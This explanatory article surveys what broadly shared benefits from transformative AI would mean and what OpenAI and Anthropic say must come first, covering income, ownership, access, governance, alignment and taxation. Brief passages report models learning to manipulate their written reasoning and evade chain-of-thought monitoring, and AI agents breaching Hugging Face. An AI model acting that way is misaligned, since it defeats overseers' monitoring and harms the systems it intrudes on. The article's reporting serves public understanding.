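# Broadly shared benefits from transformative AI: what they would mean and what developers say must come first

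## What could be shared, and what counts as a precondition

Broadly shared benefits from transformative AI are gains from very advanced artificial intelligence that reach most or all people, not only those who build or own the systems. OpenAI calls this its mission, and Meta makes a similar promise. Developers usually say that something else must happen first, such as engineers making the systems safe, governments changing how income is distributed, or computing power becoming much cheaper. People who debate these promises often misunderstand each other because a "benefit" may be money, property, the use of a tool or a say over how others use it. They may also disagree about a condition because it can be necessary but not sufficient.

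*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some economists use the term more narrowly. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) use it to mean AI that would enable machines to do every economically valuable task better than people, without human help. Firms would then no longer need anyone's work, so wages would stop being people's main source of income. Wages may keep that role under the broader definition.

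*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most of the cognitive work that people can do. Growiec and colleagues point to evidence that today's models already qualify. OpenAI defined AGI more strictly in its 2018 Charter, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a computer that excels only at chess does not count.

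*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what the people it serves intend. The definition doesn't specify who those people are, so a system could be perfectly aligned with a single owner.

### Where the promise comes from

The idea predates the companies that now repeat it. In the early 2000s, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued that at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of what a superintelligence could provide. If the gains were vast enough, even a tiny share would secure a very long and very good life, so the exact split would matter less than making sure everyone got something.

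In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom turned this into a norm, the common good principle, which holds that people should develop superintelligence only "for the benefit of all of humanity" and to serve widely shared ethical ideals. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a chapter guide from an online reading group, the proposal included starting to cooperate early, while nobody knows who will gain most, although this is hard because few people yet see the project as important. Bostrom also sketched a way for firms to commit themselves, which *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) later developed into a full proposal.

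AI researchers took up the norm at a conference in Asilomar, California. Principle 23 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) repeats Bostrom's wording almost unchanged and adds that the benefit should go to all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Two other principles separate what people can do with AI from the wealth it produces. Principle 14 says AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible, and principle 15 says the prosperity AI creates should be shared broadly. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist interviewed for Conn's *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (2018), thought the point of such a principle was to declare, before anyone knew who would have the technology, that it was "not a private good".

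In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI adopted the general norm as its own commitment. It promised to use any influence over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also said that its primary fiduciary duty, the duty to put someone else's interests first, is to humanity. The Charter gives no figure, no method of payment and no test that outsiders could use to tell whether OpenAI had kept its word.

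*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives two reasons to share the gains with people who had no part in building the technology. The first is fairness. If superintelligence might destroy humanity, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI shares that risk, so she should also share the gains if things go well. The second is insurance. Extra wealth matters less to people the more they already have, and nobody knows who will win, so most people would benefit from agreeing beforehand to redistribute some of the winnings. The same holds for power, since most people would rather be sure of control over their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none.

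### Income, ownership, access and decisions

People can share four things: *income*; *ownership* of the companies, chips and data centres that generate it; *access* to AI systems; and *decisions* about what developers build and under which rules. Having one of these does not guarantee having the others. For example, someone can use a chatbot every day without owning any of the company behind it, or hold shares in that company through a pension fund without having any influence on what it does.

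Meta mainly promises access. In *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, commits to offering free versions of Meta's AI to billions of people and auctioning additional computing power to those who want it. A year earlier, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he contrasted access with income, attributing to others in the industry a plan to automate all valuable work and leave humanity on a "dole" of the output. He argues that people with powerful tools can create and earn for themselves. A critic whom Chan and Ortutay (2026) quote replied that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open source. That goes too far, since a pupil benefits from a free tutor, but access does not change who owns the AI.

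OpenAI has promised all four at different times. Income and ownership appear in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of proposals from April 2026. Gardels quotes it at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Under the proposals, living standards should rise through lower costs and better health and education, and a Public Wealth Fund should give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". The fund could pay out its returns as cash, but unlike a fixed payment, a citizen's stake would grow whenever the fund's assets gained value. OpenAI left it to policymakers and AI companies to work out where the fund's money would come from, and Tech Policy Press called the mechanisms vague.

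A charity can also own part of an AI company. When OpenAI restructured, its chair reported that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held equity in the business worth about $130 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). That stake is meant to serve OpenAI's mission, but no member of the public owns a share of it.

In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set OpenAI the goal of giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They are more guarded about income, writing that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity, rather than a guaranteed share. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wants democratic processes, and not only the laboratories, to settle the key questions about AI. Zuckerberg also writes of giving people power, but he chiefly means that each person directs their own AI agent, which doesn't give them a vote on the rules for every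 agent. For model releases, he proposes a check by Meta's independent directors, in a company he himself describes as founder-controlled.

A developer can therefore keep the promise to benefit everyone in one sense and break it in another. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* mentions the aim that AI should benefit everyone alongside the fact that 1 billion people use ChatGPT. That number is good evidence about access, but not about the other three senses.

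### Four tests of "broad"

Whatever is shared, four tests are commonly used to measure how broadly. The *average* test measures whether the total per person has grown. The *median* test measures how much the person in the middle of the ranking has, and the *worst-off* test measures how much the person with the least has. The *relative-shares* test measures whether the division has become more unequal, regardless of the total's size.

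In a simple example, ten people earn 10 each, so total output is 100. AI then doubles output to 200, prices stay the same, and one of the ten owns the AI. The extra 100 could all go to the owner, be split equally among the ten, or go first towards a guaranteed minimum of, say, 15, with the owner keeping the rest.

| Who gets the extra 100 | Incomes afterwards | Average | Median | Worst-off | Relative shares |
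|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | One has 110, nine have 10 | 20: passes | 10: fails | 10: fails | Owner 55%, others 5% each: fails |
| Everyone equally | All ten have 20 | 20: passes | 20: passes | 20: passes | 10% each: passes |
| A minimum of 15 first, then the owner | One has 65, nine have 15 | 20: passes | 15: passes | 15: passes | Owner 32.5%, others 7.5% each: fails |

The average is 20 in every row, so a forecast of faster growth is not enough to predict which row to expect. Under the guaranteed minimum, everybody is better off than before, but nine people's share of the economy has shrunk by a quarter.

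How far it shrinks depends on the minimum. If the minimum is *m*, nine people receive *m* each and the owner keeps 200 − 9*m*. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, is 0 when all incomes are equal and approaches 1 when one person has everything. In this example it is 0.9 − 0.045*m*, which gives 0.45 when the owner takes all the extra output (*m* = 10), about 0.23 for a minimum of 15, and 0 for a minimum of 20, the equal split. For comparison, Growiec and colleagues cite coefficients for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares, so ownership is already far more concentrated than income.

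A minimum fixed in money also shrinks relative to output as the economy grows. Suppose output doubles again, to 400, and the minimum stays at 15. The owner now has 265, or 66 per cent of the total, though nobody has become poorer. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour a basic income that rises with the income from capital, or grants of capital itself.

The median and worst-off tests agree in all three rows only because nine of the ten people are in the same position. If one person loses their livelihood and falls to 2 while the other nine rise to 22, the average is again 20, the median more than doubles, and the Gini coefficient is 0.09, lower than under the guaranteed minimum. Only the worst-off test detects that one person is ruined. Patrick Lin, a philosopher whom Conn interviewed about the Asilomar principles, worried about this kind of case, in which a rule about benefiting as many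 people as possible could permit severe harm to a small group if the total went up. The phrase "as many people as possible" refers to the number of people who benefit, which none of the four tests measures.

Which test should count most depends largely on how rich the world becomes. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5 per cent of its output would pay every person $40,000 a year. They calculate that world output would have to grow to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 level, or about six doublings. The worst-off would then live well whoever held the other 95 per cent, and relative shares might seem unimportant. This reasoning assumes that further wealth soon stops adding much to a life. *Superintelligence 28* gives a reason to doubt that: if money could buy extra years of life, and not just more entertainment than anyone has time for, the rich would keep finding uses for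 it. Money also buys influence, which depends on having more than others. OpenAI's leaders seem to accept that relative shares matter, since Altman and Pachocki reject a future in which a few institutions control "most of the upside". A rise in everyone's living standards would not be enough to prevent that.

### Necessary, sufficient, and in what order

A condition is *necessary* for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and *sufficient* if it guarantees the outcome. Fuel is necessary for a car journey but not sufficient, because the car also needs an engine and a driver. Here, a *precondition* of shared benefits means a necessary condition, which may be far from sufficient.

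Alignment is the obvious example. In the ten-person economy, failed alignment could prevent the extra 100 from appearing, or wipe out the original 100 as well. Successful alignment makes the extra 100 available but doesn't determine which row of the table comes about. Bostrom's early paper already warned that a well-meaning team might give the system the wrong goals by mistake, and that selfish creators might deliberately build it to serve only themselves, which could happen without any failure of alignment.

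Zuckerberg makes the stronger claim. He writes that solving alignment is "required" if billions of people are to adopt personal AI agents, since people will not trust agents that act against their interests. He also argues that if billions of people do use and scrutinise such agents, developers must have solved alignment to individuals' interests, and that this "should be sufficient" for the balance of power on which a safe future depends. The inference from adoption to alignment holds if people never adopt misaligned agents, but they might well adopt agents whose faults they cannot see. Even if adoption does show alignment, an agent that faithfully serves a person without savings gives that person no stake in the company that runs it. Alignment might then be enough for useful access and still leave income and ownership as they were.

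The conditions that developers name fall into four kinds:

- *Technical* conditions concern the systems themselves. Altman and Pachocki list safety, alignment with human intent and human control.
- *Political* conditions require governments or the public to act. Altman writes that governments "may need to consider new economic models" if everyone is to take part in the gains. With Pachocki, he also wants an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when safety work falls behind.
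- *Economic* conditions concern prices and the demand for work. AI has to become affordable, and on Zuckerberg's account people's own capabilities have to grow at least as fast as automation does.
- *Physical* conditions concern chips, data centres and electricity. Altman calls for "huge amounts of AI infrastructure", and Zuckerberg for enough computing power to serve everyone.

Some conditions belong to two kinds. Altman wants developers to build the infrastructure and drive down its cost, but more data centres do not guarantee low prices if a few firms own them all.

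Physical preconditions also deserve scrutiny because they coincide with what the companies want to build anyway. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported that the April 2026 proposals combined a public wealth fund and a stronger safety net with faster development of the electrical grid. Tech Policy Press objected that the underserved communities OpenAI said would benefit from this expansion bear the most direct burdens of data centres and energy projects. More infrastructure may still be a real precondition for sharing the benefits of AI, because scarce computing power will tend to go to those who can pay most. But a company's request for more power stations does not show that it is willing to share the earnings from them.

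A condition can be necessary without coming first in time. Altman and Pachocki compare AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies built seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests around it. Much of that came after people had started driving. A plan to do "first A, then B" is stricter, because it delays B until somebody decides that A is complete. If A and B are supposed to advance together, outsiders can check now whether both are progressing.

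The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* sets two preconditions for developing superintelligence, one technical and one political. Its signatories want a ban on development at least until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support.

OpenAI's position is mixed. In 2023 it wrote that treating safety and capabilities separately is a false dichotomy, and that the two often have to progress together, with safety gaining on capability. Altman has elsewhere described two steps, alignment and then wide access. His April 2026 principles keep OpenAI's older approach of releasing systems gradually and learning from their use, but also allow for periods in which the company must make sure that serious problems are "sufficiently solved" before it goes further. He names governments, international agencies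 and other AGI developers as partners in that effort, but does not specify who would make the final decision.

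## OpenAI's view: align AI first, then give everyone access

OpenAI's leaders expect most people to gain from advanced AI mainly by using it. They say developers must first learn to align the most powerful systems, which must then become cheap enough for everyone. Sam Altman, the chief executive, put the steps in that order in a June 2025 essay. But in texts from before and after the essay, OpenAI treats safety work and wide use as advancing together, and it has added conditions about government policy and infrastructure.

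### How the conditions changed from 2023 to 2026

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be shared widely and fairly. Rather than make the public wait for access until alignment was complete, it favoured *iterative deployment*, in which a developer releases a system, learns from how people use and misuse it, and then releases a stronger one. OpenAI argued that this would give governments and the public time to adapt, and that mistakes would happen while the stakes were still fairly low. It wrote that it would need new alignment techniques as its models grew stronger, and that the world's institutions would need strengthening. It called independent audits and government insight into large training runs important, but did not make them conditions for going ahead. It left the question of how to distribute the benefits to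 a "global conversation".

Two years later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman put the aims in order. He wrote that the best path "might be something like" solving the alignment problem, then making superintelligence cheaper and widely available, without letting any person, company or country hold too much of it. He said "we do need to solve the safety issues", both technically and in society, and called wide access critically important because of the economic implications. Shared governance was now limited to the "broad bounds" that society would set on users' freedom. Income was no longer a separate aim. Altman expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought the world would get rich so quickly that it could consider policies it could never afford before. A new social contract would therefore develop gradually after the growth, and he did not make it a precondition.

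OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) sets a firmer and narrower rule that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". The rule covers only deployment, so it does not forbid building such a system. It also does not apply to AI at around the level of 2025, which OpenAI wanted to spread everywhere with little new regulation. The company expected access to advanced AI to become a basic utility, like electricity or clean water.

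In April 2026 OpenAI returned to the subject of income and ownership in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. The paper is best read as a statement of aims, since OpenAI called its ideas, which include a public wealth fund, "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited others to refine or reject them. OpenAI received more than 400 responses and offered research grants of up to $100,000. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), many readers wondered how far to trust the company's motives, and critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

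The passages Gardels quotes from the paper also depart from Altman's 2025 position on access. Altman wanted wide access to superintelligence itself. In the paper, OpenAI wrote that some systems may need to be controlled for safety, and that taking part in the AI economy should not depend on having the most powerful models. People should instead have AI that is useful, affordable and private. The paper also describes safety growing along with capability, whereas Altman's essay put solving alignment first.

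Later that month, in *Our principles*, Altman presented new economic models and more infrastructure as the two conditions for prosperity to be "fully realized and widely shared". Only the infrastructure is a firm requirement, since he wrote that governments "may need to" consider new economic models. He used the need for infrastructure to explain why OpenAI was buying so much computing power while its revenue was relatively small. Alignment appears not with these conditions but under a separate principle, resilience, which concerns society's ability to cope with the risks of AI.

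OpenAI's requests to governments are similarly uneven. In its *Public policy agenda* of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) asked the US Congress to require federal evaluations of the most capable models and to have a federal centre monitor progress towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. The document mentions public wealth funds once, in a list of what a more ambitious agenda "contemplates".

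Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published their plan five days later. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* gave the title as "Built to benefit everyone: our plan", and OpenAI's page now reads "Built for broad benefit: our plan". Its goal of a personal AGI for everyone on Earth is more specific than the 2025 essay's goal of wide availability. Altman and Pachocki write that powerful systems "must remain" safe, aligned and under human control, so alignment has to be maintained rather than solved once. They also write that a future with widely distributed power is safer because more of the world can help build defences. This makes access partly a means to safety, whereas in the 2025 essay it was to follow once safety was solved.

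By September, safety came first again. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) listed three aims for OpenAI: getting through the next period of AI progress safely, delivering scientific and economic benefits, and giving individuals a personal AGI. He discussed only safety, which he called "by far the most urgent", and wrote that developers must scale up their systems only as fast as their confidence in safety allows.

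### What "solved" would mean

In his 2025 essay, Altman defines solving alignment as robustly guaranteeing that AI systems learn and act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". He gives social media feeds as an example of failure, because their algorithms are very good at predicting what will keep people scrolling and exploit that short-term preference at the expense of what people want in the long run.

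The example concerns a conflict within one person, but the definition also has to cover conflicts between people. Suppose three voters must decide how to use the gains from AI. The first prefers cash payments, then public services, then tax cuts. The second prefers services, then tax cuts, then cash. The third prefers tax cuts, then cash, then services. Two of the three prefer cash to services, two prefer services to tax cuts, and two prefer tax cuts to cash, so every option loses to another by majority vote. The three therefore have no collective preference until they agree on a procedure for deciding. An engineer who could build a system that carries out any of the three options perfectly would still not know which to choose.

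The technical precondition therefore includes a political question. Altman partly recognises this, since he asks the world to start discussing soon "how we define collective alignment". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied that this shifts responsibility to society, and that the two halves of the plan conflict. If every AI agent acts on what people collectively want, it is hard to see how individual users can also have much freedom. He added that social media feeds are already aligned to the companies that run them.

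OpenAI's best answer to the conflict came in 2023, when it proposed that society agree on extremely wide limits and let individuals decide for themselves within them. Agreeing on limits is much easier than agreeing on everything. But setting them would still require settling the hardest cases, such as how much dangerous biology an AI may explain, and OpenAI could only hope that the world's institutions would eventually agree on the limits.

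The forecaster Eli Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worried instead that the social media example made alignment sound like a choice between short-term and long-term goals, when developers might fail to align a superintelligence with any goal at all. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, replied that Altman was wildly optimistic but had the right target, because anyone who can align a system with a long-term goal can align it with some goal.

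OpenAI's leaders have since described the aim of alignment in other ways. Pachocki distinguishes *goal alignment*, whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, from *value alignment*, whether it keeps to high-level principles in unfamiliar situations. He considers value alignment more important in the long run, and wants AI to act with honesty, integrity and "love for humanity". Altman wants models to follow both human values and their users' intent, as Oreskovic reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (2026). Values and intent can conflict, for instance when a user wants help deceiving someone. Neither man explains whose values should count when people disagree.

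### From data centres to dispersed power

Together, OpenAI's texts describe a chain of causes. Machines build data centres, so intelligence becomes cheap. Almost everyone can then use it, people become more capable, and power spreads out. Each link depends on an assumption that could fail independently of the others.

In Altman's 2025 essay, the chain starts when people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. Those robots then mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. This assumes that robots can do nearly all the physical work, and that things they cannot make, such as land, permits and grid connections, do not slow construction.

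Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall to near the cost of electricity once machines build the data centres. He said an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, so at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar would power about 29,000 queries. A personal AGI might need far more electricity. Running one kilowatt of hardware continuously would cost about $876 a year at the same rate, which would be affordable for many people in rich countries but not for most people in poor ones.

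OpenAI estimated in November 2025 that the cost of a given level of intelligence had dropped about 40-fold a year. At that rate, a $1,000 task would cost $25 a year later and about 60 cents the year after that. But the estimate is for a fixed level of ability, and the best systems keep improving. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suspects, according to Jack Clark's AI newsletter, that computing power will become more expensive as AI gets smarter. That could happen even while older abilities become cheaper, because a chip that can do more valuable work is worth more to whoever rents it. Lower costs also lead to lower prices only if sellers have to compete.

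Cheap AI will be widely accessible only if companies offer it to everyone and governments let them. OpenAI points to its free version of ChatGPT and reports that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it. However, the April 2026 paper anticipates restrictions on some of the strongest systems.

The next assumption is that people with access to AI will have something to contribute. Altman expects them to supply good ideas and to keep wanting things from one another, since humans care about other people and not much about machines. He and Pachocki write that people's long-term role will be deciding what is worth doing. Mowshowitz doubts that this will last. In chess, he points out, a human and a computer playing together could beat a computer alone for a short period, but then the human stopped adding anything. Altman's argument is strongest for work that people value because a person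 does it, an exception Mowshowitz accepts, and weaker for work where customers care only about the result.

Finally, OpenAI's view requires that people who become more capable also become more powerful. If AI makes everyone ten times as productive, no one gains power relative to anyone else, and a company that owns the systems can still change the price or withdraw the service. Mowshowitz asks why, given the historical record, anyone should expect those in control to give up power voluntarily. Altman acknowledges in *Our principles* that power could end up with either a handful of companies or people at large, and he wants democratic processes as well as wide access. His forecast of abundance also depends on "good governance".

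### Using AI to align AI

OpenAI's leaders say they cannot solve alignment without more capable AI. Altman and Pachocki want to build an automated AI researcher, partly because they believe human researchers will need AI systems to test ideas and find mistakes to make enough progress on alignment. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of *generalisation*, meaning how a system will apply what it learned in training to new situations, and Pachocki thinks researchers are unlikely to find one soon without stronger AI. On this view, some of the alignment work that must come before superintelligence requires first building AI that is close to it.

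This plan is not quite circular, because a moderately capable system could help align a slightly stronger one, which could help with the next. For that to work, each system must be able to do useful alignment research before it becomes dangerous, and people must be able to check its work. Mowshowitz doubts that developers can get the useful abilities without the dangerous ones. In his commentary on Pachocki's essay, also titled *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that building an automated alignment researcher and building a self-improving AI look like very similar goals.

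Pachocki says that checking the work is also getting harder. OpenAI has relied mainly on *chain-of-thought monitoring*, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. He says this method is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

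But Pachocki points out that important safety methods came out of work on capabilities. For example, reading a model's reasoning became possible only once OpenAI had built models that reason in words. He also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These cases are good evidence that progress in capabilities can help alignment, but they do not show that alignment is catching up with capabilities, which was the test OpenAI set in 2023. Pachocki concedes that alignment may not catch up. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, is more doubtful. Speaking as a private citizen, he said that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). On his account, the hope is that AI systems will find the solution while rapidly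 improving themselves.

OpenAI's stated goal in October 2025 was to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. By June 2026, it instead expected AI to do a significant fraction of its research by that date, "in tandem" with people. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes this change as backing away from full autonomy. OpenAI has still continued to automate its work, and reported in September that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

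OpenAI responds to the problem with iterative deployment and a willingness to slow down. Deployment shows how a system behaves with real users, but it comes too late to prevent harm during training or testing. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes a September 2026 statement in which Altman accepted this. He said earlier safety frameworks had focused on releasing finished models, and that OpenAI now writes a *safety case*, an explicit argument that a step is safe, before training runs it expects to make a model much more capable.

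OpenAI has also supported coordinated slowing since 2023, and in 2026 it began to act on the idea. After AI agents breached the website Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing our model development* that it was slowing some of its most advanced training runs. Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The same week, Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI could not push capabilities much further without more progress on alignment, and that he expected the leading companies to agree on a plan.

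Such a plan needs a way to tell how fast each company is moving. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki proposed comparing developers' models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better), and published OpenAI's figures as a start. Perplexity tracks capability, so it could show when to slow down, but not whether a system is aligned. Altman has said that pacing does not mean stopping, so OpenAI's position is that alignment should limit the speed of development, which is a weaker condition than requiring alignment to be finished first.

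### Trading access for resilience

Altman's April 2026 principles contain an exception to the promise of wide access. He can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", that is, let people do less with AI so that society can better withstand its dangers. For example, a developer might give a model that finds weaknesses in software to cyber defenders first, because criminals could use it too. OpenAI's policy agenda already supports "trusted access" to AI tools for cyber defence.

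The exception is awkward for OpenAI because access is its main way of sharing the gains, and it has argued that spreading power makes the world safer. If only the company, governments and selected firms can use the strongest systems, power becomes more concentrated for as long as the restriction lasts. Altman's September statement describes a "narrow middle path" between two dangers, loss of control to AI and concentrated power.

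OpenAI can reply that most people do not need the strongest model, as its April paper suggests. A slightly older system may be just as good for learning, medical questions or running a small business. It is less adequate when people compete, because a trader or software company with the best model could take customers from rivals without it. OpenAI can also say that restrictions will be temporary. Altman promises to relax them as evidence accumulates, and recalls that OpenAI once hesitated to release its early model GPT-2 over fears that turned out to be misplaced. He gives no test for when restrictions should end.

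Delaying a model keeps it from everyone, whereas restricting a finished one leaves its developer with an advantage the public lacks. After the Hugging Face breach, Altman said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. But society may need strong AI to harden. Pachocki thinks the need for defensive systems is the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he says it does not excuse recklessness.

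## Anthropic's view: safety testing, checks on power and new taxes

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also expects most people to gain from AI, but it relies more on new laws than OpenAI does. In a series of essays, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked governments to keep unsafe models off the market, restrain both the state and AI companies, approve new medicines faster, and support people whose work loses its value. In January 2026 he called substantially slowing AI development untenable, but by September he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

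### Fast growth and who would get it

Amodei's hopes and fears concern what he calls *powerful AI*, which is closer to superintelligence than to AGI. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) defines it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks that take weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggested that economies with powerful AI might grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year for a sustained period. If people deal with the risks, he expects a century of scientific and economic progress within a decade. These forecasts roughly agree. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year becomes about 7.2 times as large in a century, and would have to grow by about 22 per cent a year to do the same in a decade. At 10 per cent, it would become 2.6 times as large in a decade.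 World output would take about 44 years at 10 per cent growth, or 23 years at 20 per cent, to complete the six doublings that Bostrom and colleagues imagined.

Amodei does not expect the benefits of such growth to spread by themselves. Governments have usually hesitated to reduce inequality because growth is hard to achieve and higher taxes might slow it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argues that powerful AI could reverse the problem by making growth fast and robust but its benefits hard to share with everyone. The same abilities that produced the growth would let AI replace people, and the economy could get stuck in a state of "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality".

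His January essay explains why he doubts that workers would recover as they have before. When machines did 90 per cent of a farm job, people could do ten times as much of the remaining 10 per cent, so their work became more valuable. When machines later took over nearly all of the job, people moved to factories. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly" against a repeat, because AI is advancing faster than people can retrain and covers such a wide range of mental skills that it will also be good at the new jobs. Developers also find the gaps in a model's abilities and train the next model to fill them. He predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

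He also estimates how much AI companies might earn, starting from a value of $60 trillion a year for all labour. A company that supplied a quarter of that work at a fifth of the human cost would earn $3 trillion a year, and he imagines the industry reaching such revenues and a value of about $30 trillion. In this example, workers could lose up to $15 trillion a year in pay, while AI companies would receive $3 trillion for the same work. The other $12 trillion would go to the firms that use AI or, if those firms compete, to their customers. Even a 100 per cent tax on AI companies could not replace the lost wages on its own.

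The resulting fortunes would have few precedents. John D. Rockefeller's wealth came to about 2 per cent of US output, which would be $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had about $700 billion, Amodei noted in January. Amodei fears that a few people could come to control government policy, especially once citizens lose the influence they have from doing work the economy needs.

### What governments and companies would have to do

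Until 2026 Anthropic mainly supported transparency laws, which required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. It took this approach because Amodei thought nobody yet knew enough to write detailed rules, and he feared such rules would impose useless paperwork and miss the main dangers. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose cybersecurity capabilities could be used to attack banks and critical infrastructure, helped persuade him that the risks had become clear enough for binding regulation.

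In June he compared AI models to aircraft, which must meet safety standards before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release, but only because of those dangers, and the law would guard against political favouritism. Without such limits, officials could use this power to decide whose AI people may use. In November Amodei went further, according to the newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and the authorities could stop internal training too.

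Amodei wants to limit the state's use of AI because it could remove a check on tyranny. Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful ones, but autonomous drones might carry them out. AI could also sift through vast amounts of data to work out what every citizen thinks. He wants courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, to oversee autonomous weapons. He also wants to ban the use of these weapons inside the country and stop the government from buying bulk data from companies for domestic surveillance.

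He also wants anyone facing adverse government action, such as a regulatory case, to have AI at least as capable as the government's. This goes further than OpenAI's April paper, whose promise of access did not extend to the most powerful models.

Amodei thinks AI companies need checks as well, because they control large data centres and can influence the millions of people who use their products. These checks would spread decision-making power rather than income. He suggests that the companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products as propaganda. He also wants more separation of powers inside these companies than private firms usually have, and cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as one example.

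For medicines, Amodei worries more about too much regulation than too little. New drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the US and European approval systems, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. At that pace, a drug discovered in the third year of a decade of rapid progress wouldn't reach patients until around the end of the decade. If AI produced many more candidates, the system could be overwhelmed. Amodei wants agencies to set standards now for using computer models to replace some animal tests and simulated comparison groups to reduce the number of patients trials need. He also wants them to develop early biological signs of benefit that trials could use instead of final results. This matters most for ageing, where final results take many years to appear. Faster approval would not necessarily make medicines affordable.

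### Jobs, income and capital

Alongside the June essay, Anthropic published a policy framework for job displacement and a bill on model testing, and Amodei promised substantial financial backing. His essay sets out economic measures that become stronger as the damage grows. He argues that governments should first measure job losses more closely, since they hold data that AI companies lack. They should then pay to keep people in work, even if that makes the economy somewhat less efficient, because productivity gains would probably cover the cost.

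One such measure is wage insurance. If a worker loses a job that paid $60,000 and takes another at $45,000, the insurance pays the $15,000 difference, so the worker has less reason to wait for a similar job and can start learning a new trade. Amodei also suggests tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, training grants, and better systems for matching workers with vacancies.

Such incentives become expensive if AI is as cheap as Amodei expects. If an employee costs $60,000 a year and AI can do the same job for a fifth of that, or $12,000, a tax break would have to be worth $48,000 a year to make keeping the employee equally cheap. The government would then be paying four-fifths of the wage, which is close to income support paid through an employer.

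If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, Amodei expects that a large part of the workforce will need long-term income support. He mentions two forms: universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, and universal capital accounts, which would give people assets rather than just payments. Taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes could fund basic income. He gives no rates or amounts, and says only that fast growth should create the tax base. Americans generally pay capital gains tax when they sell an asset, so relying on that tax could let the owners of AI companies become much richer for years before the public received much.

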